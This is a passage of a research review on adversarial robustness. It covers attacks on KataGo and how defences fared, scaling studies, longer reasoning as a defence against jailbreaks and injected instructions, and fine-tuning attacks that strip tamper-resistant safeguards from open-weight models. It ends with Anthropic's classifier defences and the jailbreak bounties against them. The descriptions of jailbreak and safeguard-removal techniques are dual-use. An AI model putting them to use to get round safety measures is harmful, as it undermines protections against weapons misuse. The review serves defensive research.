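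The strongest version of the argument is that adversarial examples are evidence that today's systems offer only a "facsimile of intelligence", in the essay's phrase, and that many of the weaknesses would disappear once systems were truly intelligent. FAR.AI's researchers found this plausible but were deeply uncertain. They put a 20% probability on adversarial robustness being solved before transformative AI arrives, 45% on it being solved afterwards and 35% on it never being solved. By "solved" they meant only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe.

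Some results from image recognition supported this expectation. Several groups found that networks were more robust when they had more or wider layers, or when they were first pre-trained on a large, general collection of pictures. But most of these networks also had adversarial training, so the results are better evidence that scale helps adversarial training than that scale helps by itself.

### Why Go was a hard case

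Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested the expectation on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which was already far better than any human. In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of positions it examines per move, called visits, measures how much it searches.

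The researchers chose to attack KataGo, a Go program, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Every opponent in Go is trying to win, so strength in ordinary play should predict strength against an attacker. Self-play resembles adversarial training, and idealised versions of it provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. The attacker can only place a stone or pass, and search gives the program a chance to reject a bad move before playing it.

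The attacker could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its parameters. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, using KataGo's own network to predict its replies. They started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved. Their first adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on a technicality of the scoring rules. They prevented KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, then trained another adversary.

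The new adversary was trained with just under 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a level of search at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often that estimate fell only one move before it lost the ring.

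The adversary played Go poorly and lost to human amateurs. One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned its strategy by studying its games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. Other people have used the strategy against several other leading Go programs.

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but it still lost most games to the adversary. The adversary won 82% of games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% when it used ten million, which would take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Each figure comes from only 50 games, so the 72% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

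The ring mistake fits the diagnosis behind the optimistic view, since KataGo lacked a concept that amateurs pick up easily. But it contradicts the prediction, because KataGo had become superhuman without that concept. An optimist can reply that KataGo never really understood Go, which may be true. But if every system that fails an attack counts as one that didn't understand, the theory no longer predicts how capable a system must be before it is robust. Wang and colleagues themselves raise the better objection that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable.

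### Three attempts to fix KataGo

After seeing the attack, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which the ring trick was under way. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a retrained network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

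Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was this one, after KataGo had trained with it for longer. The second was nine rounds of training in which an adversary looked for an attack and KataGo then learned to resist it. The third was a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudges large rings. The researchers therefore trained a new program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new program won two of three games against professionals.

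The table shows how often newly trained adversaries beat each defended program.

| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Unwise gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
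| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Nearly all of these attacks were variations on the ring. People could hardly tell them apart and found them equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn each one separately. The transformer's failure shows that convolutional networks are not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that meets only opponents that play as it does may never encounter the positions that would expose its mistake.

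The defences helped. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits against the program that had gone through nine rounds, while the original adversary had won 97.3% against the original KataGo. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources, and thought that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a fully robust Go program. None of the three defences produced one, even though Go has fixed rules and a clear definition of losing.

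### Whether size alone helps

KataGo is one system in one domain, Go, whereas scaling studies compare many models that differ mainly in size. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, report the most favourable results for size. They tested 36 image models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, against altered colours, overlaid geometric patterns, added objects, image corruption and changes of artistic style. The attacks' average success rate was about 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data and about 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in parameters.

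Larger models usually have more training data, so these figures mix the two effects. To separate them, Zimmerli and colleagues fitted

attack success (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 × log₁₀(pictures) − 12.53 × log₁₀(parameters).

By this formula, ten times as much data improves robustness by less than half a point when model size stays the same. The choice of data seems to matter more than the amount. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected pictures and failed on 10.3% of attacks. Models trained on about 155 times as many pictures did no better.

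These attacks mostly applied fixed or random distortions instead of searching for the worst change to each picture. The study therefore shows that larger models cope better with distorted pictures, but not that they resist an adversary. Six people also outperformed every model tested alongside them on pictures covered by geometric patterns, and at the strongest setting even the best models got about 13% wrong.

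Among language models under real attack, the benefit of size has been less consistent. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested models with 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters that had been trained as classifiers, for example to detect spam or judge film reviews. The attacks added a short string of text chosen to cause a mistake. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, one model was easier to attack than another less than one-fiftieth its size. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

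Howe and colleagues found that larger chat models refused harmful requests more reliably under attack. But those models had already received safety training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### What an attack costs

Success rates can hide part of the effect of model size, because they count an attack that needs little computation the same as one that needs a lot. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, borrowed a measure from computer security called the work factor, the computation needed to break a system. For each attack, they plotted the share of harmful requests that had succeeded against the average number of arithmetic operations used per request, and found the number needed to reach 50%.

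They compared versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Costs are in trillions of operations.

| Attack | Cost of 50% success, 0.5B | Cost of 50% success, 7B | Success within ten steps, 0.5B | Success within ten steps, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search for a string of text | 20.0 | 399.7 | 99% | 73% |
| Rewording by another model | 15.5 | 38.9 | 99% | 97% |
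| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 99% | 94% |

The gradient attack took twenty times as much compute on the larger model, mostly because a larger model takes more compute to run. Each step of the attack runs the target more than a hundred times, and the larger model has about 14 times as many parameters. The fall in the attack's success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model resists it. But an attacker can use a template instead, and size gave little protection against templates.

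Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested one model, Tulu 3, at successive stages of training. After it had learned from example conversations, jailbreak templates succeeded on 50% of requests within ten attempts. Training on pairs of answers, with the better one marked, raised this to 67%, and a further stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers raised it to 90%. Further training can evidently make a model easier to jailbreak. The study covered only models of up to 8 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about the largest models. It also used no attacks adapted to particular defences, so it may overestimate the effort a jailbreak takes.

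### Scale combined with defensive training

Scale improves robustness more reliably when developers also train against attacks. In the experiments by Howe and colleagues, five rounds of adversarial training cut attack success on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they still used more computation in total because each example requires more computation in a larger model.

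Larger models also generalised somewhat better. Howe and colleagues trained models against strings added at the end of a text, then moved the string to 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted a string at the very beginning. KataGo had similar trouble with new kinds of ring, although in that case the adversary had found the variations itself.

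Image classifiers show the same benefit. A 2024 project used adversarial training throughout to train a network with about a billion parameters on roughly five billion examples. It reached 71% robust accuracy on ImageNet at a limit of 4/255, compared with 62.1% for the best network in Bunzel's comparison of RobustBench entries. As on CIFAR-10, scale improved robustness within a fixed limit, but the network still failed on more than a quarter of the images.

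### Longer reasoning as a defence

Since 2024, developers have also improved language models by letting them reason in writing before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested whether more of this reasoning protects OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini from adversarial attacks. They wrote that larger pre-training runs had brought limited, if any, gains in robustness, and hoped that reasoning would do better. They didn't train the models to resist the attacks they tested.

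In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it answer "42" or another wrong number. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page containing hidden instructions. With enough reasoning, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero in most of these tests. Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how long it was reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest setting and 22.6 at the highest, and a person could still break the model in an afternoon. The improvement was about the same as Redwood Research's classifier got from adversarial training.

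Longer reasoning did not help against several kinds of attack.

- For requests about misuse, an attacking model could usually remove the obvious bad intent and ask for general information instead. It succeeded within a few attempts however long the target reasoned.
- An attacker with access to the model's internals can feed it optimised vectors in place of words. With enough of these and no limit on their size, the attack succeeded nearly every time.
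- A "think less" attack persuades the model to cut its reasoning short. It worked well on o1-mini and much less well on o1-preview, and a monitor could flag unusually short reasoning.
- In what the paper calls "nerd sniping", the model gets stuck in unproductive thought. At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of reasoning chains than in those of median length.

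Zaremba and colleagues attribute the misuse result to unclear rules and a mismatched grader, since an answer to the reworded request may not break any policy. This explanation is a fair defence of the model's reasoning, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to prevent misuse. Reasoning helps a model apply a rule, but much of the difficulty in preventing misuse is deciding what the rule should forbid.

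*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) independently found similar results when it varied the reasoning length of 12 open-weight models from 100 to 16,000 tokens. One model, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to about 75%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed in any model.

Wu and colleagues also found that longer reasoning can be a disadvantage when users can read it, as they can with open-weight models. A model may mention a secret or a harmful detail while working out that it should not reveal it, and each extra token adds another chance of such a leak. When the researchers judged one model by its reasoning instead of its final answer, its robustness to injected instructions fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. They caution that this does not necessarily cause harm in practice,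 since an attacker who wants an agent to act on an injected instruction gains little from seeing the agent consider and reject it.

Reasoning also seems to build on earlier defensive training more than replace it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning gave a model that handles images and text little protection against altered images. After the researchers adversarially trained the part of the model that processes images, the same reasoning helped significantly.

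### Whether defenders gain faster than attackers

Even if scale helps defenders, attackers have more computation each year too. Howe and colleagues measured how much an attacker has to spend to keep a 2% success rate as the defender spends more on adversarial training. The relation is roughly

A = k × D^s,

where D is the defender's computation, A is the attacker's, and k and s are constants for a model of a given size. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. In their main example, spam detection, s was below 1 for every size of model they studied, so attackers gain ground if both sides' budgets grow at the same rate.

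Larger models had a higher k, so the attacker needed more compute from the start. Howe and colleagues therefore suggest that defenders might eventually gain the advantage if they keep enlarging models as well as training them against attacks. This is the best evidence for long-run optimism, but it extrapolates well beyond the models they tested. The slope was also worse for defenders when the attack differed from the one used in training.

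The Go results so far support the same conclusion. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary against the version of KataGo that had been through nine rounds of adversarial training. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, and training it took less than 5% of the computation used to train that version of KataGo. This comparison exaggerates the attacker's advantage, because most of KataGo's computation had gone into making it good at Go. Within the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. But the defender also has to do that search if it wants to train on attacks before anyone uses them, and an attacker needs to find only one that the defender missed.

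## Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning of open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change it, usually by fine-tuning it, or training it further on new examples. By 2024, two research groups had built models with safeguards that seemed to survive thousands of harmful examples or training steps. In December 2024, another team broke both sets of safeguards, mostly by rerunning the original attacks. Since then, the most durable approach has been to keep dangerous material out of the training data from the start.

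### Why downloads change the problem

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and ban accounts. It can do none of this once people run the model on their own computers. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) note in *Self-Destructing Models* that users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could remove its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Vetting the people who may download a model also gives limited protection. Meta did this with its Llama model, which leaked anyway, and nobody can recall copies already in circulation.

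That leaves safeguards inside the model, but fine-tuning easily removes ordinary refusal training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) write in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that this takes only a handful of steps, each an update of the model's parameters on a small batch of examples. If refusal training suppresses harmful abilities without removing them, as Sheshadri and colleagues argued, a little retraining should bring them back.

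No safeguard can make a harmful ability impossible to restore, because an attacker with enough data and computing power could train a model from scratch. Henderson and colleagues therefore aimed to make fine-tuning as expensive as starting again. They defined the computation that a released model saves the attacker as

saving = C(untrained model, p) − C(released model, p).

Here C is the computation needed to reach performance p on the harmful task. For an ordinary open-weight model, the saving is nearly all the computation used to train it. A perfect safeguard would reduce the saving to zero. They left measuring this saving to later work and instead tested how well an attacker could do with a limited number of examples.

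Later papers had more modest goals. Tamirisa and colleagues considered attackers who could run only a limited number of training steps, such as 500. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) aimed to make an attack take more steps than the attacker could run. They added that a defended model must still perform well on ordinary tasks, resist harmful examples unlike those used to build the defence, and remain trainable for harmless purposes. Without the first and third conditions, a developer could meet the goal by making the model useless.

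### Training against a simulated attacker

Henderson and colleagues adapted adversarial training to this problem. In the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues, the inner attacker changes an image. Here the inner attacker changes the model's own parameters, by fine-tuning a copy on the harmful task for several steps. The outer update then adjusts the original model so that this fine-tuning would have worked badly, while keeping the model good at a permitted task. The objective is

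min over θ of [ L_good(θ) − average over k of L_harm(θ_k) ],

where θ is the original model's parameters, θ_k is the copy's parameters after k steps of attack, and each L is the error on one of the tasks.

Henderson and colleagues tested this defence on a very small language model that was meant to identify people's professions from short biographies, but not their gender. Even after an attacker had tried 50 combinations of fine-tuning settings, the defended model was about as bad at identifying gender as an untrained one. Penalising the model for encoding gender, without simulating an attacker, gave no protection. Simulating 16 steps of an attacker's fine-tuning was enough to resist attackers who took up to 1,000. But the test covered only one forbidden task, known in advance, on a tiny model, and the researchers called it "only a first step".

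Rosati and colleagues' method, RepNoise, trains a model without a simulated attacker. It teaches the model to predict harmless text well and harmful text badly, and pushes the model's internal activations on harmful text towards random noise. They reasoned that an attacker would find it hard to rebuild harmful answers from noise. To test this, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 10,000 harmful questions and answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the undefended model's harmfulness score rose from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74, while the score with RepNoise rose only to 0.12 or 0.13.

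Tamirisa and colleagues returned to nested training with a method called TAR, which they applied to Llama 3 8B. They first scrambled the model's activations on hazardous text, then repeated these steps 750 times:

1. Fine-tune copies of the model on hazardous text, for 64 steps each.
2. Measure how uncertain each copy is about the next word of such text.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attacks would leave the copies more uncertain. Tracing the effect of each adjustment through all 64 steps would take too much computation, so TAR treats the change made by the attack as fixed.
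4. In the same update, keep the original model accurate on ordinary text and its activations there close to what they were.

Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures the model's uncertainty, where each p is the probability of one possible next word. A model that gives four words a 25% chance each has an entropy of 2 bits. One that gives a single word 97% and three others 1% each has about 0.24 bits. Tamirisa and colleagues chose to reward entropy because the more obvious reward, a high error after the attack, only trained the model to make the attacker's error rise sharply for the first few steps before it fell back to a low level. When they rewarded entropy instead, the error eventually stayed high throughout the simulated attack.

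They evaluated the result on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to weapons. Random guessing scores 25%. The table shows average accuracy after up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

| Subject | No defence | Best earlier method | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% |

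TAR also cut accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. A version meant to preserve refusals did less well. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded against it 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that some types of fine-tuning could still defeat the safeguards, and concluded that progress was possible.

### Running the same attacks again

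Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested RepNoise and TAR using the models their designers had released. They first ran each original attack five times with the original code, changing only random elements such as the order of the training examples.

For RepNoise, the most successful of the five attack runs made the model almost as harmful as an undefended one in two of the three settings tested. The re-test of TAR repeated three attacks of 1,000 steps each. TAR's designers had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on the biology questions to about 45%. In the re-test, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the undefended model's score. The originally reported figures all lay within the range of the new results, so the designers had not misreported them, but an attacker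 can repeat an attack and keep the best result.

The attacks also worked more reliably with a widely used training program than with the designers' own code, and a slight change of settings made an unreliable attack on TAR succeed consistently. Qi and colleagues traced part of TAR's protection to instability in the first few steps of fine-tuning, which an attacker could avoid. Like gradient masking in image classifiers, this instability obstructed the usual attack without removing the weakness. Before any fine-tuning, an early version of TAR scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format but more than 45% on the same questions in a chat format.

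Both methods were supposed to remove harmful information. Qi and colleagues reasoned that if the information were gone, training on unrelated data could not bring it back. Yet fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its willingness to answer harmful questions. The TAR model largely regained its score on the hazardous biology questions after fine-tuning on text its designers had meant it to keep. Both models had evidently retained much of the harmful information.

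The re-test also found more damage to TAR's useful abilities than the original paper reported. Accuracy on school-level mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and the model often gave garbled answers even to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

Qi and colleagues recommended that researchers testing a safeguard's durability state which changes to a model it is meant to survive, design attacks for that particular safeguard, repeat them with different random choices, check for side effects, and report the worst result. An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps and reported an average over 28 attacks, which obscured the two that largely broke the defence. The final version claims resistance to "hundreds of steps". Qi and colleagues accepted that a limited safeguard can still be useful, for example if it stops ordinary users from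 removing protections by accident. They compared an honest claim about a safeguard to the rating on a safe, which might certify that the safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

An attacker can't uncover knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without material related to biological threats. They searched the training documents for a list of technical terms. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training set. In another version, they used a small language model to check flagged documents in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of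 the computation used for training, and they found no loss of unrelated abilities.

They then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on harmless data quickly disabled circuit breakers, the method of Zou and colleagues, but did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

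This is the best published result on durability, but the models were weak to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until they could reach 50% on the WMDP biology questions, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. To deal with such guessing, they discarded questions that other models could guess from the answers alone and ran a second test that did not show the options together. But a multiple-choice test measures knowledge of facts, not the ability to help someone build a weapon. Tests on small models also can't show whether a much more capable model could work out the missing facts from the biology it still knows.

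Filtering also does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models did well on them when given a passage containing each answer. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker who can find such passages could also read them without the model, so the model may be of little help. That argument is reasonable for simple facts, but less so if the attacker needs a capable model to explain the material and apply it.

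Filtering training data suits dangers that depend on specialised knowledge. It would do much less against fraud or harassment, since a model can write a convincing scam using only ordinary language skills. Filtering also has to happen before training, so a developer who wants to protect a finished model this way has to train a new one. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding deliberately false documents about biological threats to the training data. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on tests of knowledge about biological threats.

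Anthropic studied filtering at about the same time. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, Anthropic tested its models right after training, without the fine-tuning attacks that make the *Deep Ignorance* result informative about open-weight models.

### Stronger tests in 2026

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks, with 40 combinations of settings for each attack on most models. The researchers scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that rule, an attack can seem to succeed while making the model much less capable. One model's accuracy on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18% when the researchers optimized the attack only for harmful answers.

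Every model's harmfulness rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. Five of the 21 models had special defences, most of which made little difference. TAR reduced the worst score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model, but even before any attack, the model with TAR scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, down from about 45%. Hossain and colleagues themselves also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood all the attacks while leaving the model useful. In a smaller trial, size gave no protection. Fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples raised the harmfulness of Llama 3 70B to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

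Some defences helped against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data. When the researchers tuned a defence called Booster for this attack, it cut harmfulness afterwards from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. These results suggest that safeguards could survive careless fine-tuning, but all the defences tuned this way failed against the full-strength attack.

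Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best safeguards tested by other teams last only several hundred. They did not test data filtering, so the 10,000-step result still depends mainly on tests by the people who built the filter, as the early claims for TAR and RepNoise did. There is a better explanation for why filtering should last, but it still needs to be retested by people trying to break it.

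Researchers have also begun to change what they measure. *TamperTest* tracks a model's safety throughout fine-tuning instead of comparing only the start and the end, which makes it easier to see how much work an attack takes. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that someone running a model on their own computer may not need to retrain it, because they can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with much less effort.

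### What developers test before release

A developer who expects attackers to remove a model's safeguards can estimate how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025 (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). It fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was still less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its threshold for high risk, and this contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

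The test required only that the model be fairly harmless without its safeguards, not that the safeguards last. That is a sounder basis for release than any tamper-resistant safeguard published so far, but it stops working once open-weight models become capable enough to be dangerous. It also depends on the developer finding attacks as effective as those outsiders will find later, with better tools and unlimited time.

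*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that leading developers of open-weight models were thoroughly testing them for dangerous abilities after removing the safeguards. It also noted that Meta generally published no figures for such abilities in its Llama models. By August 2025, several developers, including OpenAI and Meta, had said that they filter training data for harmful content. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked.

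Open-weight models have become more capable. Amazon (2026) released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026 and promoted the freedom to customise it. On Amazon's own software engineering test, Ergo scored 65.4%, compared with 55.3% for GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model of the previous generation.

### What it costs to remove a safeguard

The forum essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200. At the same price per step, the several hundred steps that defeat the best safeguards added after training would cost around $10. This comparison is rough because the cost of a step depends on the model and the batch size. But even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, the attack would cost $1,000, far below the $30,000 available to the novice attacker in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues.

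A novice may not have to remove the safeguards themselves, because one skilled person can do it and publish the altered model. People already distribute "uncensored" versions of open-weight models. A safeguard therefore has to deter the most capable person willing to share the result, which is much harder than deterring a typical attacker. By this standard, the forecast that training could make a finished model's safeguards durable has so far failed.

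Data filtering has done better, since the $200 attack failed and the cost of restoring the missing knowledge by fine-tuning is unknown. But the attack used only about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, so its failure is far from proving that an attacker would do as well to train a model from scratch. The cost might be more of an obstacle for larger models. If the number of steps stayed the same and the cost per step rose in proportion to the number of parameters, the same attack on a trillion-parameter model would cost about $29,000. However, a larger model might relearn the material in fewer steps, and the essay's author knew of no rigorous study of how tamper resistance changes with size. An attacker who already has the dangerous documents can also put them in the prompt, which costs almost nothing.

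## The case for layered classifier defences

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can add protections that don't depend on the model, such as filters and identity checks. The service might then be reliable even though the model is easy to fool. By 2025 leading developers were relying on this approach to stop their services from helping users with weapons, and Anthropic had published detailed tests of it.

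### Security without a robust model

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, made an early version of the argument, aimed at ordinary businesses. Suppose a normal model has accuracy A, attackers supply a share p of its inputs, and every attack on it succeeds. A robust model is less accurate by an amount z, but does equally well on attacked and ordinary inputs. If all mistakes cost the same, the two models break even when

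z = A × p.

If A is 95% and p is 1%, the robust model is worth having only if it is at least 94.05% accurate.

The result changes if attacks do more damage than ordinary mistakes. If a successful attack costs r times as much, the same reasoning gives

z = A × r × p / (1 − p + r × p).

If r is 100, the robust model would be worth using even if it lost 47 points of accuracy. Raff and colleagues accepted that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, but thought businesses usually have cheaper ways to make attacks rarer. A company can require a credit card to sign up, retrain its model regularly so old attacks stop working, check a random sample of predictions by hand, or look into customers whose queries don't fit their apparent business.

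They reviewed eight reported attacks and judged that such measures could have dealt with most of them. Robust models mattered most where attackers had already stolen data or could take the product apart. In one case, researchers reverse-engineered the list of trusted software in an antivirus program installed on home computers, then used text from the trusted programs to get malicious files accepted. Attackers can also take apart an open-weight model.

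Developers of language models moved towards protections outside the model in 2024 and 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* cites work from 2024 which argued that filtering outputs would stop many known jailbreaks. In 2025 OpenAI added a fast classifier to some of its products to flag conversations about biology for a slower, more careful check. That December, Coulton (2025) reported in Bloomberg that the company planned to "mitigate risk through layered safety stack". By August 2026, GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* had described five practices in use among developers: filtering training data, further training of the finished model, monitoring, access control and testing before release.

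### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's system puts one classifier on what the user writes and another on what the model answers. Anthropic built them as follows.

1. Staff wrote a "constitution", a list in plain language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, explaining school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A language model with no refusal training wrote requests in every category, along with answers to them.
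3. Software multiplied these examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also generated new attacks from descriptions of existing techniques.
4. Anthropic fine-tuned language models on the results, together with a pool of harmless conversations, to serve as the input and output classifiers.

After every token, the output classifier scores how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Users can therefore read an answer as the model writes it, but the system can't reverse a decision to stop. To account for this, training gradually replaces each score with the highest one so far. If the first three scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, the third counts as 0.7.

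To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the constitution and generate new training data without collecting examples by hand. Without the list of permitted content, the classifiers block too many harmless requests.

### The tests of 2025

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 183 active participants knew how the system was built and, by Anthropic's estimate, spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

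Anthropic then replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with refusal training. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it further to 0.5%. The 16% rate was low, probably because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards.

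Anthropic tested an improved version, limited to chemical weapons, on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. According to its announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points. The rise in refusals, about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, was not statistically significant. Broader coverage seems to increase refusals, since a version with rules for all four kinds of weapon refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

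Anthropic generated both the training attacks and the test attacks, so the classifiers might have learned to recognise only its methods. To check this, it held out 5,681 attacks that used techniques absent from the training variations, and the guarded system also refused more than 95% of these. However, the attacks didn't adapt to the system's replies. And if attempts were independent, a 4.4% success rate would give an attacker about an 89% chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 50 tries.

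In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack the improved system for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic has since described this as a result of its bug bounty, but the earlier bounty on the prototype found no universal jailbreak.

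The week's rules favoured the attackers. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a novice trying to build a weapon would find hard to judge. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate people who kept triggering them and patch any weakness it found. But a real attacker might spend much longer than a week.

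### The 2026 successor

Further testing exposed a weakness in the original design, in which the input classifier checked only the prompt and the output classifier checked only the answer. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through a longer text, or have the model answer in a code that looked harmless without the prompt that defined it. Such tricks also make the model less useful. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Anthropic still worried that attackers would find versions that did less damage to the answers.

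*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, replaced the separate prompt and answer classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that judges the answer together with the prompt. This more than halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but raised the cost of the safeguards by 50%.

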